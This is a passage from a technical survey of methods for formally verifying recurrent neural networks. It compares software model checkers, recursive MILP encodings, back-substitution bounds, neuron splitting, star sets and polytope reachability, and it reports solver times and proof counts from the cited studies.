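| 8 | 3,476 | 10.3 | 0.35 |
| 10 | over 3,600 | 111 | 0.38 |

Finding the violation took less than half a second at every horizon. Over the last two steps, the time to check the true property rose from 10.3 to 32.5 to 111 seconds, roughly tripling each time, as one would expect with three possible moves per step.

Bugs in a recurrent network can take many steps to appear, because its memory may let a small error accumulate before the output goes wrong. The one-neuron network needs 100 steps to reach 300, so a search that stops at step 10 would find nothing unusual.

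### Running software model checkers on network code

One can translate a network into C and let a software model checker unwind its loops instead of unrolling the network by hand. The proof then covers the floating-point program itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate why this matters with the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger input. A verifier that assumes real numbers would therefore prove that SoftSign never decreases, even though it sometimes does in the program.

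*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of their benchmark, which includes recurrent networks in C. These are Hopfield networks, an older type in which the neurons feed their outputs back to each other until they settle on a stored pattern. They have 4 to 64 neurons and run for one to four iterations. Each property requires the network to restore a pattern of all ones when almost half of its entries can start anywhere between −1 and 1.

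The researchers ran six software verifiers on all 607 properties, including CBMC and ESBMC, a similar tool based on SMT solvers. All six gave many wrong answers relative to correct ones, probably in part because they did not fully support C's mathematical library, which contains functions such as tanh. About half of the undecided cases were larger networks on which the verifiers reached the 900-second time limit.

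The 2025 study used 912 problems and eight verifiers, again including 80 problems with Hopfield networks. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11 percent of the problems and incorrect ones for 3 percent, so about one verdict in five was wrong. Supplying the code for the missing mathematical functions barely helped. Manino and colleagues also found that the tools could not reliably handle more than one neural layer at a time. This is a serious limitation for unrolled networks, because every step adds at least one layer.

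Quantized networks are a more natural target for model checking because their arithmetic operates on a small number of bits. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song et al., 2021) takes this approach.

The software tools are improving, though unevenly. According to Manino and colleagues, most of them did far better on the first benchmark in 2024 than in 2023, after its release drew attention to the problem, but the second benchmark has had a more moderate effect so far. The second benchmark has been part of SV-COMP, the annual software verification competition, since the 2026 edition.

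## What makes an unrolled query cheaper to solve?

The easiest way to reduce solving time is to encode each hidden state only once, instead of building a new unrolling for every action as Akintunde and colleagues do. Tighter bounds also reduce it by showing that more neurons are stable. Some methods avoid the single large query by passing sets of hidden states through the cell one step at a time.

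### Writing each step once

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* turns the recursive encoding of Hosseini and Lomuscio into a short procedure. To build the constraints for step t:

1. If t = 0, return the constraints on the environment's starting state and on h_0.
2. Otherwise, build the constraints for step t−1.
3. Add variables for the new environment state and the new hidden state, with one copy of the constraints that compute them from the previous ones.

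Every call adds the same number of variables. If one transition of the whole system needs v variables, of which d are binary, then t steps need at most (t + 1)·v variables, of which at most (t + 1)·d are binary. The count is therefore linear in t, even with several agents.

The MILP still contains one copy of the transition per step, although both papers present the recursion as an alternative to unrolling. The recursion removes only the explicit feed-forward network. For an open-loop query, the constraints are essentially those of an unrolling with skip connections.

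The recursion doesn't supply bounds for the neurons. The 2025 paper writes a ReLU as h ≥ z, h ≥ 0 and h = d·z, but the last equation isn't linear because it multiplies two variables. An MILP needs the big-M inequalities instead, which require a lower and an upper bound on z.

### Fixing stable neurons first

The tool in the 2025 paper computes bounds by passing ranges for the state through the steps one at a time, using interval arithmetic or linear bounds. If the final range satisfies the property, the tool stops. Otherwise, it removes the binary variable of every neuron that is stable within these ranges, then solves the smaller MILP. The paper calls this "adaptive splitting", although it removes case splits.

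The paper illustrates this with a small network that receives two new inputs, p and q, at every step, each between 0 and 1:

```
a   = ReLU(q − p)
b   = ReLU(p + q)
h_t = ReLU(a − b + h_{t-1}),   with h_0 = 0
```

The task is to prove that the output is at most 2 after two steps, and also after three. Interval arithmetic puts a in [0, 1] and b in [0, 2], so a − b can be as large as 1. The upper bound on h_t then rises to 1, 2 and 3 over three steps, which proves the property at step 2 but not at step 3. (In the MILP for step 3, the paper misprints the threshold as 3, which the intervals would have proved.)

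The sum p + q is never negative, so b = p + q. Fixing this neuron removes one of the three binary variables at each step, leaving six instead of nine for three steps. Two cases remain for a:

- If q ≥ p, then a − b = (q − p) − (p + q) = −2p.
- If q < p, then a − b = −(p + q).

Neither expression can be positive, so h_t is 0 at every step. The intervals did not establish this because they allow a = 1 and b = 0 together. In the network, a = 1 requires q = 1, which makes b at least 1.

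Linear bounds would have settled step 3 without an MILP. The triangle relaxation gives a ≤ (q − p + 1)/2, and subtracting b = p + q leaves

a − b ≤ 1/2 − 3p/2 − q/2 ≤ 1/2.

The upper bound on h_t then rises by only 0.5 per step. It is 1.5 at step 3 and first exceeds 2 at step 5.

### How much time this saves

The clearest comparison in the 2025 paper uses the simulated lunar lander, whose controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property is that the craft's angle is within a given limit after t steps. These are the solving times in seconds for a limit of π/30:

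| Steps t | RNSVerify | Recursive MILP | Recursive MILP with bounds and fixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 (bounds alone) |
| 2 | 195.3 | 12.5 | 0.1 (bounds alone) |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 (bounds alone) |
| 4 | 1,728.7 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 7 | over 10,000 | 147.6 | 100.7 |
| 9 | over 10,000 | 776.0 | 234.8 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

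Most of the speedup comes from the recursive encoding, which was 4 times as fast as RNSVerify for one step and 111 times as fast for five steps.

With adaptive splitting, queries that needed the MILP solver ran 1.3 to 4 times faster than with the plain recursive MILP, across all three angle limits tested. This is less than the paper's claim of around another order of magnitude for the larger horizons. Speedups of ten times or more occurred only in the seven queries that the bounds settled by themselves, all within the first three steps. The speedup tends to increase with the horizon, so it might reach tenfold on longer runs.

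Even so, solving time grows faster than the query. Between 4 and 10 steps, the query becomes about 2.5 times as large, while the fastest method takes 12 times as long. In the paper's tests on teams of two and four agents that have to reach landmarks, solving time rose almost exponentially with the time bound. Each agent had two recurrent layers of eight units.

Bounds alone also rarely settled queries outside the lander experiment. They settled none of the pendulum swing-up queries, and every result for Cart Pole, in which a cart balances a pole, required the MILP.

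Reusing answers could also save time, as the Cart Pole results suggest. For a controller with 32 units, the tool proved in 41 seconds that the pole's angle never exceeds π/40, but it spent 7,571 seconds on the limit π/20 and timed out on π/30 and π/10. If the first proof is correct, the other three limits also hold, because they are all larger. It therefore makes sense to try the strictest version of a property first.

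### Linear bounds through all earlier steps

Back-substitution keeps track of how the hidden values depend on the same inputs, which interval arithmetic ignores. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* uses it to bound a weighted sum of the hidden values at step t. For an upper bound:

1. Replace each hidden value h with a linear function of its pre-activation z. Use an upper line if h has a positive coefficient and a lower line if the coefficient is negative. For a stable neuron both lines equal the ReLU, so this adds no error.
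2. Replace z_t with W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b, and collect the coefficients of h_{t-1}.
3. Repeat for step t−1, and so on back to h_0.

This gives a linear function of the inputs. If each input has its own range, you can easily find the maximum by setting each input to the end of its range that gives the larger value.

Recall the rotation cell with W = [[0.8, −0.6], [0.6, 0.8]] and b = (4, −2), for which interval arithmetic wrongly marks both neurons as unstable from step 7 on. Let the starting values be u and v, both in [4.5, 5.5]. At step 1, both neurons are active, so each hidden value equals its pre-activation. Substituting these values into the first pre-activation at step 2 gives

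0.8·(0.8u − 0.6v + 4) − 0.6·(0.6u + 0.8v − 2) + 4 = 0.28u − 0.96v + 8.4.

At u = v = 5 this equals 5, and its largest deviation from 5 is exactly 0.5·(0.28 + 0.96) = 0.62. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 0.98.

The same happens at every later step. The coefficients of u and v at step t form a row of W^t, and since W is a rotation, that row always has length 1. The absolute values of its entries therefore sum to at most √2, so both pre-activations stay within 0.71 of 5. At step 7, back-substitution gives [4.41, 5.59], while interval arithmetic gives [−0.27, 10.27]. The tighter bounds prove that both neurons are active at all steps, so the query becomes a linear program, without the 28 binary variables that the intervals would have required for T = 20.

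Back-substitution doesn't always beat intervals when neurons really are unstable. In the one-neuron network h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} + x_t) with inputs in [−3, 3], the first pre-activation lies in [−3, 3]. The abstraction-refinement paper uses two parallel lines for such a neuron, here z/2 below and (z + 3)/2 above. For the second pre-activation, this gives

z_2 ≥ x_1/2 + x_2 ≥ −4.5,

but interval arithmetic gives the correct lower bound of −3, because it uses the fact that h_1 is never negative. The upper bound is 6 either way. An implementation should therefore compute both kinds of bounds and keep the better one.

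Zhang and colleagues mention a similar technique for feed-forward networks and say that it adds little computational overhead. For a recurrent network, the cost grows with the square of the horizon. Bounding the n pre-activations at step t means carrying n rows of coefficients back through t − 1 earlier steps, and each step back takes n³ + n²m multiplications. For all T steps this adds up to

(n³ + n²m)·T(T − 1)/2

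multiplications for the upper bounds and as many for the lower bounds. A cell with n = 16 and m = 2 needs about 1.8 million in total for T = 20 and 183 million for T = 200. Interval arithmetic would need about 11,500 for T = 20. But even 183 million multiplications usually take less than a second, so back-substitution is cheap compared with an MILP search that runs for minutes.

In general, one can't simply extend the coefficients computed for step t−1 to get those for step t, because the choice between upper and lower lines depends on the signs of the coefficients, which can differ for each bound.

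### Splitting a few neurons in order of time

If the linear bounds fail to prove a property, splitting an unstable neuron at zero can tighten them. The abstraction-refinement method creates one branch where the neuron's pre-activation is at least 0 and another where it is at most 0, then recomputes the bounds for all later steps in both branches. The property is proved if both branches satisfy it.

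The paper gives an example with two steps and two unstable neurons. Neuron 2 at step 1 has bounds [−0.04, 0.09], and neuron 4 at step 2 has bounds [−0.02, 0.05]. The network's chosen class scores at least 0.18, but another class might score up to 0.21, so the proof fails. After splitting the neuron at step 1, the chosen class scores at least 0.23 and the other class at most 0.19 in the positive branch. In the negative branch, these bounds are 0.27 and 0.17. The proof succeeds in both branches, so the neuron at step 2 doesn't need to be split.

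Splitting every unstable neuron would bring back the exponential search, so the method splits only some of them. It selects these by SHAP-style attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much each hidden value contributes to the score of the chosen class. In the experiments, it split the five unstable neurons with the largest contributions in order of time, since a split at an early step tightens the bounds at all later ones. The limit was 31 splits per configuration, which is enough to split all five neurons in every branch (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31).

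The tests used the first 50 inputs from CIFAR-10, with each image cut into a sequence, and the first 50 from a dataset of pen strokes of handwritten digits. For each input, the researchers raised the change allowed at each step from 0.005, by 0.001 at a time, until the linear bounds failed, then tried splitting. The table shows how many of the failed proofs splitting completed, totaled across networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden units.

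| Data | Steps | ReLU networks | tanh networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 89 of 140 | 93 of 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 62 of 147 | 76 of 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 47 of 150 | 45 of 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 47 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 54 of 150 | 58 of 150 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 19 of 150 | 31 of 150 |

These success rates are less impressive than they look because the method had to prove robustness only for the first change size at which the linear bounds failed. A success may therefore extend the certified range by as little as 0.001. Splitting also always took longer than computing the linear bounds alone, especially for tanh networks, which need new bounding lines in each branch.

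For small LSTMs, the method splits at the point that leaves the least area between the bounding lines, instead of always splitting at zero. In each of the four networks with 7 steps, it completed at least 8 of 50 proofs that had failed, and 15 in the best case.

The method returns "unknown" when it runs out of splits or candidate neurons. The property may still be true but need more splits, or a split of a neuron outside the top five. An "unknown" result doesn't mean the network is vulnerable, because the method never searches for a counterexample.

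A larger budget would not necessarily help, because in each branch the published formulas still take the final bound over the whole input range, including inputs that belong to the other branch. Suppose h = ReLU(x) with x in [−3, 3], and the goal is to prove h ≥ −1. In the positive branch, the formulas replace h with x and give a lower bound of −3, so the proof fails. An MILP solver would keep the constraint x ≥ 0 in that branch and get a lower bound of 0.

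### Star sets

Reachability methods compute the set of all possible hidden states at step 1, then at step 2, and so on. Tran and colleagues represent these sets as star sets, or stars. A star contains all points of the form

c + α_1 v_1 + … + α_k v_k,

where c is a centre, the v_i are fixed vectors, and the numbers α_i satisfy a list of linear inequalities. This form makes each part of a recurrent step easy to compute:

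- To multiply by W and add b, transform c and the vectors. The inequalities stay the same.
- To add the new input U x_t, append its vectors and its inequalities to the list.
- To apply a ReLU to an unstable neuron, split the star in two. One part has z ≥ 0 and stays as it is. The other has z < 0, and its value for this neuron becomes 0.

For the one-neuron network, the first step gives two stars, one with h_1 = α_1 for α_1 from 0 to 3, and one with h_1 = 0 for negative α_1. The second step splits each in two, and after T steps there are 2^T stars. With n hidden units and p ReLU outputs, there can be up to 2^(Tn+p) stars.

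In Tran and colleagues' method, a star after T steps has mT variables for the inputs and an inequality for every split. It therefore contains much the same information as an unrolled query with one fixed activation pattern, although they emphasise that the method does not unroll the network. One advantage is that patterns with the same early steps share the work for those steps. Another is that the exact method returns every input sequence that violates the property, not just one.

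They tested the exact method on the small speaker-recognition network from Jacoby and colleagues' comparison, with the same 25 inputs. The number of stars varied enormously between inputs:

| Input | Stars, T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 15 | T = 20 | Seconds, T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 40 | 0.62 |
| 22 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 20.21 |
| 21 | 2 | 26 | 288 | 3,194 | 161.90 |
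| 24 | 3 | 34 | 377 | 4,181 | 377.53 |

Ten of the 25 inputs still had only one star at T = 20, while inputs 21 and 24 together took 87 percent of the total time. The star counts for input 24 are Fibonacci numbers five places apart, so the number of stars grew by a factor of about 1.62 per step, which is exponential but much slower than the worst case. On average, the exact method was about ten times as fast as RNSVerify at T = 20, but slower than the invariant-based RnnVerify.

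The tools also give different answers. RnnVerify and RNSVerify had proved the property in every case, but Tran and colleagues found violations for 12 inputs at T = 20, possibly because Jacoby and colleagues compared the top speaker only with the runner-up, whereas the star method checks whether any other speaker can win. That may not explain everything, because Tran and colleagues say that RnnVerify still proved all 25 cases when they raised the allowed change from 0.01 to 1. Running the violating sequences through the original network would show whether the violations are real, but Tran and colleagues do not report doing this.

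#### Keeping a single star

Tran and colleagues also offer an approximate version that avoids the exponential growth. It encloses each unstable ReLU in its triangle instead of splitting the star, so there is only ever one star. Each step adds at most n variables and 3n inequalities for the hidden neurons. This version is sound but not complete.

The slowest part is computing tight bounds for each triangle, which takes two linear programs per neuron. A relaxation factor sets how many neurons get quick estimates instead, from none at no relaxation, where linear programs give every neuron exact bounds, to all at full relaxation. At settings in between, the method uses linear programs only for the neurons with the largest triangles.

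The next table compares this version with RnnVerify at T = 20 on the six larger speaker-recognition networks. Each cell gives the number of properties proved out of 25 and the average time in seconds.

| Units in the recurrent layers | RnnVerify | Star, no relaxation | Star, full relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 / 4.98 | 23 / 0.08 | 23 / 0.05 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 / 8.31 | 9 / 91.68 | 6 / 0.28 |
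| 4 | 12 / 150.75 | 25 / 0.13 | 24 / 0.05 |
| 4 and 2 | 15 / 14.07 | 18 / 14.28 | 15 / 0.33 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 / 2.61 | 21 / 509.02 | 12 / 0.43 |
| 8 | 2 / 14.37 | 17 / 10.60 | 9 / 0.07 |

Neither the star method nor RnnVerify is always faster. On a network with a single recurrent layer of four units, the star method without relaxation was more than 1,000 times as fast as RnnVerify and proved twice as many properties. With two layers of four units, it took almost 200 times as long as RnnVerify but proved 21 properties, compared with RnnVerify's 8. With full relaxation, the star method was fast on every network but proved fewer properties on five of the six.

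Over all horizons, the star method's advantage over RnnVerify was larger than Tran and colleagues claim. They write that on the four networks with at least four units in the first layer, RnnVerify proved 1,241 properties and the star method 1,672, a gain of 35 percent. But their detailed results add up to 968 for RnnVerify and 1,666 for the star method, a gain of 72 percent. Jacoby and colleagues reported nearly the same total for RnnVerify, 969.

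### Polytopes

Zhang and colleagues also propagate sets, but they represent each one as an ordinary polytope, stored as both a list of corners and a list of the inequalities that define its faces. At each step, an MILP solver lists every activation pattern possible for the current polytope. The cell is linear on the piece of the polytope that each pattern cuts out, so the method can map the corners of that piece directly and then compute the new faces. Each MILP contains one copy of the cell, however long the sequence is.

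Listing the activation patterns exactly can rule out combinations that separate bounds on each neuron would allow. In the paper's example with two neurons and one input x, both neurons are unstable, so separate bounds would allow four patterns. The first neuron is inactive only if x is at most −0.05, and the second only if x is at least 0.5. They can't both be inactive for the same x, so the solver returns only three patterns.

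The number of polytopes can still grow exponentially, and the network from the dot-motion experiment runs for 110 steps. Zhang and colleagues reduced the work in several ways. They first adapted a training method that makes networks easier to verify, which significantly reduced the network's size without making it worse at its task. The network they verified has only seven hidden units. During verification, they used three techniques:

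- **Early stopping.** If interval arithmetic shows that everything reachable from a polytope is safe, the method drops that polytope.
- **Merging.** When there are more than about 50 polytopes, the method merges pieces that came from the same parent into one larger polytope. If the merged version reaches the unsafe region, it returns to the exact pieces and continues from there.
- **Invariants.** If the cell maps a safe polytope into itself, the method needn't follow it any further while the input constraints stay the same.

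The invariant technique depends on the cell having the same weights at every step, which an ordinary feed-forward verifier doesn't exploit.

The main experiment tested whether the network always makes the correct choice when all the evidence points the same way. It covered 30 ranges of evidence, each with a time limit of 100 minutes. Zhang and colleagues compared their methods with the star sets in NNV, using either exact sets or an approximation that replaces them with boxes. "Easy" ranges are those interval arithmetic can settle.

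| Method | Easy ranges (of 19) | Hard, positive evidence (of 8) | Hard, negative evidence (of 3) | All (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polytopes with early stopping | 19 | 4 | 0 | 23 |
| The same, with merging | 19 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| The same, with invariants instead | 19 | 8 | 0 | 27 |
| NNV, exact stars | 16 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| NNV, approximate | 19 | 3 | 3 | 25 |

For positive evidence, the difficulty was the number of sets, which merging and invariants reduce. The polytopes for negative evidence were hard to compute because of their shape, with about 100,000 faces within 15 steps. NNV uses stars, which don't list their faces, so it solved these three ranges in half a second on average. But the invariant technique has to check whether one star lies inside another, which requires converting a star back to an ordinary polytope.

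Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a single strong piece of evidence could overturn the choice when all the other evidence pointed the other way. On these 48 harder queries, exact stars solved 29 and polytopes with invariants solved 23. On the queries they solved, exact stars took 30 seconds on average, compared with 804 seconds for polytopes with invariants.
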